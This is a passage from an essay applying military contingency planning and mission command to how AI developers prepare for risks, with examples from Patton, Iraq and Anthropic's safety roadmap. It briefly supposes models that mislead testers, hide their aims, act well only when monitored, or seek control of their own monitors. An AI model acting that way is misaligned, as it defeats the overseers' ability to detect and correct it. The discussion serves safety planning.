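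When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month after the paper, it had tested the model but still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold of being able to help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had decided in advance to apply stronger protections if it couldn't tell. The case does not show a sudden jump in ability, but it suggests that gradual progress may not give developers the clear, timely evidence that Google DeepMind's approach relies on. Google DeepMind could do the equivalent by deciding in advance what evidence against continuity would make it stop and revise its approach, and by naming the person who must look for that evidence before each large training run.

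## Branches, sequels and decision points

Planners who rely on an uncertain assumption need to know what they will do if it fails. In US doctrine, the staff usually prepare a branch for that case along with the base plan. They also prepare sequels for the period after the operation and mark decision points so that the commander knows when to choose.

### What the terms mean

A branch is an option prepared for a stated contingency. It may change a force's mission, the way the force faces or the direction it moves. Suppose again that a staff plans to fly citizens out of a foreign capital. If rebels bring their guns within range of the airport, a branch might send everyone to the port instead. The operation is still an evacuation, and much of the base plan still applies, including the lists of citizens and the assembly points.

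A sequel is a follow-on operation prepared for a possible outcome of the current one, such as success, stalemate or defeat. If the evacuation succeeds, the troops guarding the airport might go home. If half the citizens are still in the city when the airlift ends, the troops might stay to protect them while diplomats negotiate. If rebels capture some of the citizens, the next operation might be a rescue. A commander may finish an operation without using any branch, but every operation has an outcome, so some kind of sequel will always follow.

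A decision point is the time, place or event at which a commander must choose whether to take a branch or sequel. A staff could write an excellent plan for evacuating people by sea without working out how early the ships have to sail. The commander would then have a branch but no decision point, and might not order the change until the rebels had closed the road to the port.

An AI company could apply all three terms to a training run. Its base plan might be to train a new model and give it access to the company's code. A branch might be to finish training on computers with no outside connection if the model begins to mislead its testers. The sequels might be to release the finished model, keep it for internal use, or delete it. One decision point would fall just before the company gave the model access to the code, because some damage the model could do with that access would be hard to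 undo.

These meanings follow the 2020 edition of *Joint Planning*. Air University's *AY26 JC5520 Syllabus* assigns a newer edition, dated July 1, 2025, for a course on joint campaigns. Branch, sequel and decision point kept much the same meanings through several earlier editions, so the new one is unlikely to have changed them much.

### How staffs find branches

The easiest way to find where a plan needs branches is to check its list of planning assumptions, since any of them could prove false. If the neighboring country refuses to admit the aircraft, the airlift needs another destination, so the staff should prepare a branch for that case. If the embassy has overestimated the number of citizens by a tenth, the same plan will work with a few empty seats, so it doesn't need a branch.

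A staff's intelligence officers also describe several actions the enemy might take and pick out at least the most likely and the most dangerous. The rebels outside the capital will most likely block the roads and wait for the foreigners to leave. The most dangerous thing they could do is shoot down a full aircraft. A staff that planned only for the most likely action would usually be right, but it would have no plan if the rebels shot down an aircraft. Staffs often build the base plan around the most likely action and write a branch for the most dangerous one.

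Planners find branches in a wargame that they would miss when writing a list, because they have to follow each move to its consequences. Students at Air University use a method called "action-reaction-counteraction". One group of officers makes a move from the plan, a second group replies as the enemy, and the first group responds. In the evacuation, the planners might land the first aircraft at dawn. The officers playing the rebels shell the fuel tanks but leave the runway intact. The planners want to keep flying, and only then notice that their aircraft cannot get home without refueling. They could add a branch to the plan for bringing in aircraft with more fuel and fewer passengers.

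The staff will learn little from a wargame if the people playing the enemy go easy on the plan, perhaps because their commander wrote it. A good game can reveal enemy actions that the staff have no reply to, but it does not predict which actions the enemy will take.

An AI company could play a similar game about a theft or a deceptive model, with a red team responding to each safeguard as the company introduced it. The players would know much less about how a superintelligence might behave than officers know about artillery, but they could still discover ordinary gaps, such as relying on a single engineer to disconnect a data center when that engineer may be asleep in another time zone.

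### Attaching a decision to information

A commander cannot use a decision point without knowing that it has arrived. Staffs therefore work out what information the decision depends on, where to observe it, who will collect it, and the latest time it would still be useful.

Suppose the ships for the sea evacuation need 24 hours to reach the port. The rebels' heavy guns are on the far side of a river, and once they cross its only bridge they need 30 hours to get within range of the airport. The staff assign a drone crew to watch the bridge. When the crew report the guns crossing, the commander has six hours to decide whether to call the ships if they are to arrive before the airport is in range.

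If the ships needed 36 hours, a report from the bridge would come six hours too late. The staff could move the ships closer beforehand or look for an earlier sign, such as the rebels loading their guns onto trailers. That sign would be less reliable, because the rebels might be taking the guns somewhere else. Planners often have to choose between a clear signal that comes late and a doubtful one that leaves time to act.

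This arrangement also protects a commander who does not want to abandon the airlift from the common temptation to wait for one more report. The staff have already told the commander that waiting beyond the sixth hour means choosing the airport.

### Third Army turns north, December 1944

On December 9, 1944, Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of the US Third Army, gave his commander, General George Patton, a special briefing. For weeks Koch's section had reported on German forces north of Third Army's path, near the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region mostly in Belgium and Luxembourg. The U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* describes how Koch now used those reports to outline a possible German counteroffensive, which would fall outside Third Army's zone but threaten its flank. The Americans had five divisions immediately available in the area, and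 Koch estimated the Germans would outnumber them two to one.

Other Allied staffs also knew that the Germans had assembled a tank army. D'Este writes in *December 16, 1944* that they thought it was there to defend Germany, and he calls Koch the lone exception. This may be a little unfair to the intelligence chief of the neighboring First Army, who also warned of a German attack that month but expected it farther north. Koch had asked what the Germans were capable of doing, while most Allied officers had settled on the explanation that seemed most likely from what they saw.

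Third Army's base plan was an offensive toward the Rhine, due to start on December 19. By Koch's later account, Patton kept to it but had his staff begin outline planning in case the Germans struck in the north, which they did on December 16. General Omar Bradley, Patton's superior, ordered one of Patton's armored divisions north that evening, but at first he thought the German attack was a minor one meant to disrupt Patton's offensive. According to HistoryNet, Eisenhower immediately disagreed with that assessment.

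On the morning of December 19, before leaving to meet Eisenhower at Verdun, Patton gave his staff three possible lines of attack. The historian Kevin Hymel recounts that each had a code name. "Cent" ran north through Diekirch and would cut off the bulge in the Allied line at its base. "Nickel" ran from Arlon to Bastogne, a Belgian town where several main roads met. "Dime" was an attack on the tip of the bulge, wherever that turned out to be. Patton wrote down the names for his chief of staff, Hap Gay. Once Patton knew what Eisenhower and Bradley wanted, he would telephone Gay with the right name.

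At Verdun, Patton promised to attack with three divisions within three days, according to the National Park Service's *Eisenhower and the Battle of the Bulge*. The attack began on December 22. According to the U.S. Army's official history of the campaign, Eisenhower had set its direction, north from Arlon, and its immediate task, relieving the American troops surrounded in Bastogne. Patton had preferred the plan called Cent, but the task he received was close to Nickel, which his staff had also prepared for. His tanks reached Bastogne on December 26.

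Patton had a detailed warning from an intelligence officer a week before the Germans attacked. The film *Patton* (1970) makes the episode look like a feat of instinct. In the film, Patton lists the reasons for thinking that no major offensive is coming, then concludes that one is. Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, calls the sequence that follows, up to the Verdun conference, "great cinema".

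The episode is good evidence that planners can save time by preparing several options before they know which one they will need. The staff only had to think of a few directions Eisenhower might reasonably choose and do the work that each required, such as deciding which roads the divisions would take. Much of that work was probably useful for more than one direction.

Patton's example is weaker evidence for detailed planning done long in advance. His staff produced the three options in days, and some were probably no more than outlines. This was possible because Third Army already had trained divisions, trucks, fuel and a staff used to moving them. Someone who favors the permissive reading of doctrine could fairly say that Patton's example shows able people with good resources responding quickly. An AI company in the same position would need resources it could redirect as easily.

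Nobody can say exactly how much time the preparation saved, because we can't observe how Third Army would have done without a plan. The example is also selective, since writers retell it because the branch turned out to be useful. Staffs prepare many branches for attacks that never come, and a fair estimate of the value of branches would have to include the hours spent on those.

### Iraq after the invasion, 2003

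The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. They had planned the invasion in detail, but *After Saddam* (Bensahel et al., 2008), a study for the research organization RAND, found that they had planned much less thoroughly for the period afterward.

US planners assumed that Iraqis would greet their forces as liberators, that the country would become reasonably secure, and that the Iraqi ministries would keep working. According to *After Saddam*, these assumptions went largely unchallenged, and nobody made plans in case they were wrong. Senior commanders also assumed that civilian authorities would take responsibility after the war, so they focused mostly on the fighting.

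All of this proved wrong within weeks. Looters stripped many of the ministries in Baghdad, leaving officials with no offices to return to. US troops, who were too few and mostly had no orders to intervene, did not stop them. An insurgency grew over the following months.

In doctrinal terms, the occupation was a sequel to the invasion, and the planners' version of it worked only if things went well. They could have planned a branch for each of their assumptions. A branch for the ministries ceasing to work would have required troops to guard the buildings, people who could run a water system or a payroll, and money to pay Iraqi officials. It takes months to find such people and bring them to a war zone. Patton could choose among divisions he already had, but commanders in Baghdad could not get several thousand military police in the second week of April.

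The planners prepared for large numbers of refugees, food shortages and burning oil fields, which mostly did not happen on the scale they feared. These preparations were sensible, but the planners had not prepared in the same way for the assumptions behind their main plan to be wrong. A long list of contingencies can therefore give false comfort if it leaves out this kind of failure.

Branches might not have saved the occupation of Iraq. In *Mission Not Accomplished* (2006), Bensahel also blamed a dysfunctional process among government agencies and, during the occupation, a lack of civilian staff that left soldiers leading much of the reconstruction. Those agencies might have quarreled over a good branch or ignored it. Contingency plans also do little to stop leaders from making bad decisions, such as when the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003 and put hundreds of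 thousands of trained men out of work.

The 2008 study's criticism of senior commanders is more convincing because the US Army paid for the study, which might have been expected to blame civilians instead. But the researchers knew how the occupation had turned out, which made the fatal assumptions easier to identify.

For AI companies, the most relevant mistake may be the commanders' belief that someone else would take over. A company might expect the government to take charge once its models become dangerous enough, or expect its future models to solve the safety problems that its researchers cannot. Either may happen, but the company should find out whether any official has agreed to take charge, and with what staff, and plan a branch in case none has.

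### Keeping the number of branches down

Skeptics of contingency planning often object that it never ends, because each yes-or-no question a plan depends on doubles the number of possible futures. Six questions give 64 paths, and ten give 1,024. No staff could write a plan for every path, and a company trying to build superintelligence faces many more than ten uncertainties.

However, planners need a branch only where they would do something different. The evacuation might depend on whether the airport stays open, the port stays open, the rebels have missiles, fog settles on the runway, a neighboring country admits the aircraft, and a ceasefire holds. These six yes-or-no questions give 64 combinations, but the commander may have only three choices: fly people out, ship them out, or tell them to shelter where they are. Shelling, missiles and fog would all lead the commander to use ships. Patton's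 staff similarly prepared three lines of attack, although the German advance could have stopped in many places.

Some plans will still have more branches than anyone can afford to prepare. Doctrine tells commanders to use judgment here and gives them no formula, but ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suggests a simple one. Prepare a response in advance when both of these conditions hold:

- preparation time > warning time
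- probability × loss avoided > cost

Preparation time is the time needed to make a response ready. Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of the contingency and the moment a response must be in place. If a response takes two weeks to prepare and the warning will come two months ahead, the company can wait for the warning and prepare the response only if it needs one. If preparation time is longer than warning time, a company that waits for the warning will not be ready in time.

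Comparing cost and benefit removes contingencies that are too unlikely or too minor to be worth preparing for. "Probability" is the chance that the contingency will arise during the period the plan covers. "Loss avoided" is how much worse things would be if the response were not ready, so it is lower for a response that would probably fail.

Planners can also shorten the remaining preparation by doing the slowest parts first, and lengthen the warning by watching for earlier signs. Koch's briefing lengthened the warning for Third Army, giving its staff a week to think about a German attack that surprised most of the Allied command.

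### A worked example

Consider an invented AI company that is making a two-year plan. All the figures are illustrative.

The company worries that a model in training will turn out to be far better at breaking into computer systems than anyone forecast. Foreign spies would then have a strong reason to steal the file that contains the trained model. A security upgrade that could probably stop them would take 12 months, because the company would have to order special hardware, rebuild part of a data center and vet its staff. Tests during training would give about three months' warning before the model was dangerous enough to need that protection.

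The company also depends on an outside firm to run some of its safety tests, and that firm might close. The firm's contract requires it to give six months' notice, and the company could find and train a replacement in two months.

| | Security upgrade | Replacement testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 12 months | 2 months |
| Warning time | 3 months | 6 months |
| Probability over two years | 20% | 30% |
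| Loss avoided | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Probability × loss avoided | $200 million | $3 million |
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $1 million |
| Decision | Prepare now | Improvise if it happens |

The security upgrade meets both conditions. If the company waited for the warning, it would have a dangerous model and inadequate protection for nine months. The upgrade is worth its cost at any probability above 8 percent ($80 million divided by $1 billion), so managers do not need to be sure of the 20 percent figure. Two executives who put the chance at 10 and 40 percent could still agree to order the hardware.

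The testing firm's closure is more likely, but the company can safely improvise its response as long as someone reads the firm's letters, because it has six months to do two months' work. That is true even though preparing would seem to be worth the money, since $3 million is more than $1 million.

The company might save money by splitting the upgrade. Suppose ordering the hardware and vetting the staff takes nine months and costs $20 million, while installing everything takes three months and costs $60 million. The company could do the ordering and vetting now and install the equipment only if the tests gave a warning. Its expected cost would be $20 million plus 20 percent of $60 million, or $32 million, instead of $80 million. But this would leave no room for friction, so if one delivery came two weeks late, the model would be exposed for two weeks. A cautious company might pay somewhat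 more to install the slowest equipment early.

Comparing cost and benefit is less useful for the worst contingencies. If the possible loss is the death of everyone on Earth, even a tiny probability seems to justify any expense, so the company can no longer use the comparison to decide how much to spend. It could still rank its options by how much risk each dollar removes. Preparations that serve many branches, such as a tested way to shut down every copy of a model within minutes, would probably rank near the top.

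Comparing the two times is often easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, because engineers can reasonably estimate how long their own work will take. Warning time is harder to judge when the contingency is a deceptive model. A model that successfully hid its aims might give no sign until it did damage, so the warning time could be zero. Any response that takes time to prepare would then meet the first condition, and the company would have to prepare it before seeing any evidence of a problem. This is a reason to prepare more branches against misalignment than against dangers that develop in public view.

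### Five parts of a usable branch

A planner can condense this doctrine into a test with five parts, though no military publication sets them out as one list. A usable branch has:

1. a trigger, meaning the stated condition that calls for the branch;
2. an indicator that someone watches, meaning an observable sign that the trigger has occurred or soon will;
3. a named decision-maker, with a deputy who can act if that person is away;
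4. a prepared action, specific enough for people to start carrying it out at once;
5. resources that will be ready in time.

Patton's arrangement on December 19 had all five elements. The trigger was an order to attack north, the indicator was what he heard at Verdun, and the decision-maker was Eisenhower. Patton's staff had prepared three actions, and his divisions could move within the time he promised.

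A company's promise to "take appropriate measures if a model shows signs of deception" would lack nearly every part of a decision point. It includes a rough trigger, but it doesn't define which signs to watch for, assign anyone to watch for them or make the decision, or specify which measures to prepare.

The invented company could do much better with its security upgrade. The trigger might be a model in training that can break into well-defended networks without human help. The evaluation team would test for this every two weeks, since quarterly testing could use up the whole three months of warning. The head of security would decide whether to act, or her deputy in her absence. The prepared action would be to move the model to the protected part of the data center and cut the number of people with access from 400 to 30. The branch would work only if the company had finished that part of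 the data center by then. If half the hardware was still on order, there could be nowhere safe to put the model, even if the head of security made the right decision on the first day.

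## Commander's intent and mission command

Even good branches won't cover every event. Officers far from headquarters then have to use their own judgment, which armed forces try to guide with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Mission command is the wider practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how to do it within that intent. An AI company might cite both ideas to explain why it has written few detailed plans, since its engineers often know more than its executives about what a model is doing.

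### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) uses the joint definition of commander's intent, which begins "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation". The statement may include the broader reason for the operation, the key tasks the force as a whole must do to succeed, and the end state, which is the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Commanders are supposed to write the statement themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it.

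A mission statement is narrower than the commander's intent because it gives a unit its task. In the evacuation example, it might tell a brigade to fly citizens out through the airport when the government gives the order. A concept of operations describes how the parts of the force will work together. For example, one battalion might hold the airport while another brings people there by bus. If shelling closes the airport, the mission statement and the concept of operations become much less useful. The commander's intent should still apply because it states the purpose of using the airport and buses.

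A corporate vision is broad too, but a company hopes to keep it for decades, and employees can seldom tell whether they have achieved it. An intent covers one operation and describes conditions that someone can check. A good one for the evacuation might be:

> We are here to get our citizens out before the fighting reaches them, without joining the war. We must keep at least one way out of the city open and account for everyone on the embassy's list. At the end, every citizen who wants to leave is in a safe country, and our troops have come home without fighting either side.

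An empty one for the same operation might be:

> We will carry out a safe, timely and professional evacuation that puts people first. Every member of the force will show initiative and uphold our highest standards.

Suppose a captain is leading ten buses to the airport when she meets a militia roadblock, and her radio is dead. The first statement gives her good reason to turn toward the port despite her orders, and it rules out shooting her way through. The second doesn't help her decide, because turning back would be safe, pressing on would be timely, and she could call either one professional. A quick way to test an intent is to look for a tempting action that it rules out.

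### Whether intent gets through

Officers often write intents that don't fit the definition. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intents, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Dotterer complained in *Commander's Intent* that company commanders put so much guidance under that heading that it became hard to distinguish from the concept of operations. One brigade commander at the Army's training center in California wrote a long intent that mostly listed each unit's tasks. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he stated the intent better by replying that if the battalion failed, another unit would not be able to get through.

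Even a clear intent can fail to guide the people who receive it. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer, and David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, studied this in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write his own, including an intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief him on them.

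The researchers next gave everyone two reports of events that the battalion's plan did not cover. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander explained what he would expect his company commanders to do, then compared this with what they said they would do.

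Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these decisions, or 53 percent, matched their intent. But in three of those cases, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander's reasoning seemed broadly right. If those six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

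The 34 percent figure may be too low. Mission command lets subordinates choose a different method, so a commander who accepts an unexpected decision may be using it properly. Counting those three decisions as matches, but not the lucky ones, gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent. That is still poor for professionals who had the order in writing and a week to prepare, especially since the intent statements contained enough information to guide them.

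Sixteen officers in a paper exercise are a small sample, and a company commander who disagreed with his superior may sometimes have had the better idea. Sometimes the problem was something other than communication. Some officers had weak tactical knowledge, and a few wouldn't act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission after events elsewhere had endangered the battalion's larger goal, a mistake that intent is meant to prevent. In general, the company commanders who matched their superior's intent had referred to it, and the others had not.

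The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and the longer-serving ones did no better, so practice may help more than time. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes the explicit intent a commander issues from the implicit intent behind it, meaning the expectations and limits he leaves unsaid. The paper's sample intent, "Mission first. People always", leaves much unsaid, since two officers could issue those words and want opposite things when the mission and the people conflict.

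The researchers designed a folding card that helps a commander make up a scenario, ask "what if" questions and discuss the answers with subordinates. They tested it with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, and the teams' shared understanding of intent improved after two hours. The researchers were testing their own product, and better agreement in a discussion may not last into an operation. Still, an AI company could easily copy the method. Its head of safety could ask each team leader what they would do if a model passed every test but behaved oddly with customers, and compare the answers with her own.

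Commanders can also ask subordinates to explain the plan back to them. On April 4, 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the South's resources for war. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see the plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant could tell from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign was meant to help the other Union campaigns.

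### From Jena to the US Army

Mission command grew out of Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Over the next thirteen years, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau rebuilt the army. They and their successors came to see that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if he were free to act on what he saw. Moltke later made giving commanders this freedom a normal way of running an army, and it entered the German regulations in 1888. It became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

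In a passage quoted by Field in *Review Essay*, the historian Eitan Shamir writes that the realities of the time left Moltke little choice in his style of command. Prussian armies had become too large and too spread out for one man to direct every move. A general with better communications might have made more of the decisions himself, as many later generals did.

American officers had similar ideas by 1905, when Army regulations required an order to contain "everything which is beyond the independent authority of the subordinate, but nothing more". But commander's intent did not formally enter US Army doctrine until 1982, after a decade in which the military tended to centralize decisions. The failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran helped persuade the Army to give more power to commanders on the scene.

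In 2012 the Army began using "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a staff function, and a system of people and equipment, and officers came to expect different things from it. In the 2019 edition of its doctrine, the Army brought back "command and control" for directing forces in general and kept "mission command" for the approach that leaves decisions to subordinates where the situation allows.

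### What commanders delegate and what they keep

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Most of these are established before an operation. Units become competent through training, and officers learn to trust one another and see problems in similar ways through shared experience. The commander then states an intent and issues mission orders, which tell each unit what result to achieve without dictating how.

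Under disciplined initiative, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. They then have a duty, not just permission, to act within the commander's intent, and they report to the commander when they can. Risk acceptance means commanders estimate risks, reduce them where possible and then act without waiting for perfect information. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, in which a commander risks the force without reasonable information about the likely result.

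On the night of July 9, 1943, high winds scattered US paratroopers who were supposed to form a buffer in Sicily ahead of the troops landing by sea. Acting on their own initiative, small groups attacked nearby enemy forces, cut telephone lines and blocked roads. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. The Army's account draws on a popular article and may be somewhat embellished. But the paratroopers could help the landing from almost anywhere on that part of the island, so knowing the purpose of the operation was more useful to them than knowing the route from their planned drop zones.

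Subordinates have much less freedom where units depend on one another's timing. In an air assault, the Army controls the flight and landing precisely and gives units more choice once they are on the ground. Similarly, pilots in the evacuation could not choose their own landing times because the airport has only one runway, while the captain could still choose her own streets.

In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, commanders knew the purpose and had plenty of initiative, but nobody coordinated their movements. General Moshe Dayan later described how he would give a commander a target and a route, and tell him to reach the Suez Canal in 48 hours and not to ask for more men or weapons. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan concluded that with so much improvisation and so little control, his army's "capacity for misadventure" had no limit.

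An AI company could quickly make the same mistake. Suppose its security team suspects a theft and shuts down a group of servers, without knowing that another team uses them to monitor a model it distrusts. Each team has acted sensibly within the company's intent, but the model is now running unmonitored. A short rule about whom to call before shutting down shared systems would have prevented this.

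### Armies that profess it and don't practice it

The US, British and Israeli armies have all adopted mission command, "with mixed success", according to the publisher's description of Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011). Each army turned to it after a shock: defeat in Vietnam for the Americans, the hard-won victory in the Falklands for the British, and, for the Israelis, their performance in the 1973 war and later in Lebanon. As Field recounts, Shamir found a "gap between theory" and practice in all three, because each had to adapt a German idea to its own culture. Shamir thought an army could close the gap only through its education, training and personnel policies, a sensible use of technology, and clear relations with civilian leaders.

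Shamir's evidence is stronger on how the armies adopted the idea than on how they have used it since. Field, an Australian brigadier who otherwise admired the book, called its 25 pages on recent wars almost cursory. Others have also reported a gap between adopting the idea and using it, though. Hoffman's review, *Transforming Command* (2011), quotes the book's foreword by the American general H. R. McMaster, who thought that enthusiasm for high-technology warfare had begun to eclipse mission command before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

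Better communications seem to tempt senior officers to interfere. In Small Wars Journal, a US colonel described being ordered by a general to cease fire when he believed his men were about to be hit. He concluded that the military had "officially embraced but shunned" mission command. The colonel was describing his own dispute, and the general may have known something he did not.

Planning times also suggest tight central control, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's complaints. During the Vietnam War, the US military took 24 hours to produce the order that assigns aircraft their missions. By the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 air war over Kosovo, it took 72 to 96 hours, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, which attributes the delay to the common practice of slowing lower-level units to match the pace of headquarters. Some of this control may have been wise,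 since one misdirected bomb can damage an alliance. But a military with a century of doctrine still found it hard to delegate, so a company's statement that it "empowers its teams" is weak evidence that it delegates.

### The release of nuclear weapons

Commanders never delegate everything. The U.S. Army tells them to identify the decisions that only they can make, and lists the level of risk among the reasons for tighter control. U.S. nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because only the president can order their use. Crews check that an order is authentic before they act on it, coded locks secure many of the weapons, and no crew member can launch one alone. An officer who believes that a launch would further the president's intent still has no right to order one.

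Mission command depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If the captain with the buses chooses a bad road, she can turn around, and her commander can send help. Nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile or undo its effects, so letting a well-informed subordinate act quickly with one is rarely worth the risk that she is wrong.

Central control is also risky, because an enemy might kill the president before he could give an order. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. He approved instructions that set out who could act and in what circumstances, rather than relying on the commanders' general sense of what he wanted. The arrangement was therefore more like a prepared branch than mission command.

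The rules for launching are also much stricter than the rules for not launching. Firing a weapon takes several people, but one person who doubts an order can refuse to take part. An AI company could set up its approvals the same way. Releasing a model's weights (the file that contains the trained model) to the public is irreversible, so it should require joint approval from a few senior people. Pausing a training run usually costs some money and delays the work by a few days, so the company can let many more people do it.

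### What a developer would need

A developer that said it relied on mission command would first need to state its intended end state. For a new model, that might be "Within six months the model is either switched off or helping our researchers under monitoring we have tested, and we know which of its abilities we failed to predict." An engineer could check whether the company had reached this end state, which would not be possible with one as vague as "We have developed the model responsibly."

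She would also need to know which limits she may not cross, however good her reasons. For example, the company might forbid anyone to give a model control over the systems that monitor it. Some engineer will eventually have a persuasive case for doing so, perhaps because the model would fix a monitoring fault faster than people could. The limit is useful because it spares her from weighing that case under deadline pressure.

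Staff would need training as well as talent. Widder (2002), a German major general, used the capture of the Belgian fortress of Eben Emael in May 1940 as an example of *Auftragstaktik*. The lieutenant in command landed far from the fortress when his glider came down early, and a sergeant took charge until he arrived. The sergeant's initiative depended on preparation, since the small force had rehearsed the assault for months and brought explosives designed for the job.

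Finally, someone on duty would need the authority to stop work. An engineer who can only recommend a pause has much less freedom than the captain with the buses, who can turn around without asking. The company would also have to support people who paused a run in good faith and turned out to be wrong, because others may be unwilling to pause one after seeing a colleague lose a bonus for it.

Some of a developer's subordinates are now AI agents, which makes delegation harder. The Army treats trust and training as reasons to loosen control, and officers build trust over years of shared experience. Developers have worked with each new model for a few months at most, and a misaligned model may have learned to behave well only when it detects monitoring. A company could therefore reasonably give its engineers wide discretion and its AI agents very little. Handing an agent a broad goal and calling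 that mission command would be a mistake, because the method assumes trust that the agent has not earned.

### Company missions and Anthropic's Roadmap

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) states that Google DeepMind is committed to developing its technologies responsibly and staying ahead of emerging risks. Both statements give a purpose, but neither describes an end state that staff could check or rules out anything an employee would be tempted to do. If a model began acting strangely in the middle of urgent medical research, an engineer could cite the benefit of humanity to justify either shutting it down or letting it finish.

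Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a commander's intent. The roadmap, last updated on October 19 (Anthropic, 2026), lists safety goals, most of them with target dates. The company hopes that announcing them will act as a "forcing function" that makes its departments work together. The public version leaves out sensitive details, but the full text is open to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

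The goals resemble key tasks, and the Roadmap explains most of them well. For example, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to check them for suspicious behavior by people or models. The stated purpose is to prevent theft, sabotage and tampering with how it trains models. An employee who couldn't keep one kind of record would therefore know enough to look for a substitute. Many of the officers who wrote intents hundreds of words long explained less to their subordinates.

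The Roadmap is weaker on the end state, above all for alignment. Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave in line with Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles it hopes they will have. Until October, Anthropic also had a goal with a target date for this, which its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves. The long-term aim was for serious violations in real use to be rare, or to happen only when a user deliberately defeats the safeguards. That is close to a proper end state, but it covered only violations that Claude itself could detect, so it might have missed those of a model hiding its aims.

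Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. The company had done much of what it promised, including making the study of models' internal workings an important part of its alignment assessments, but it had tested its own arguments about alignment less than it had intended. It said it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. The Roadmap still had dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but none specifically for alignment, where the company's staff would most need guidance in an unfamiliar situation.

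Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target for its broadest security goal is July 1, 2027. A commander would want to know what the staff should do if these capabilities arrived before the preparations were finished.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the Roadmap's goals as non-binding. Commanders also change key tasks, so this matters less than it may seem. In May, for instance, Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security to put more people on ordinary security improvements, and published its reasons. A general might similarly shift troops to a more promising attack.

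Limits are different, because they are of little use if the people they bind can move them. The Roadmap is part of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz criticized in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for lacking fixed limits on releasing models. He sympathized with a company that could not yet name all its red lines, but wrote that "if you cannot articulate any red lines, that is not a good sign".

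The retired alignment goal did assign one important decision to a specific person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The officer could let staff start using a new model internally before the alignment audit was complete, and "usually will", as Anthropic put it. The audit then had to follow within a reasonable period. Naming the decision-maker and admitting what that person will normally decide is good practice. But the arrangement lets work go ahead on incomplete information, which suits a decision the company can reverse. If a misaligned model could do lasting damage in its first week inside the company, the audit should come first.

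### The case for relying on a capable team

Someone could accept all this and still think that a company with an excellent safety team needs little more than a clear purpose. The team works with the models every day, while executives see summaries. It may have thirty members who talk daily, so it has fewer chances for misunderstanding than a battalion of several hundred, and its members can ask their boss when they are unsure. A detailed plan would take up their time and might commit them to methods that are obsolete within months.

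Anthropic's record partly supports this view. One of its alignment goals called for a special check of training data. Staff ran the check, found that it caught nothing the existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. If the company had treated the goal as a rigid order, staff might still be running the check routinely.

A goal about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, is an even better example of what mission command is supposed to produce. In February 2026 Anthropic said that by January 2027 it would find a way to discover jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them, but it left the method largely open. Its staff built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in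 all 24 comparisons. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months, and the team finished almost three months early.

But besides talent and a purpose, the team had a precise test of success, a deadline, and the resources to do the work. This approach is harder to apply to alignment because nobody has an equally good test of whether a model is safe, and a team can't easily correct its course without knowing whether it is succeeding. The officers in Shattuck and Woods's study were also capable and well briefed, but at least 15 of their 32 decisions were not what their commanders wanted.

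A safety team also can't supply everything it might need in an emergency. For example, only the company's leaders can order a better-protected data center a year before it is needed. The U.S. Army expects senior commanders to leave the details of current operations to subordinates and use the time saved to develop branches and sequels. Executives who adopted mission command in full would therefore have to prepare for the contingencies that their safety team could not handle alone.

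## Which contingency branches AI developers have written

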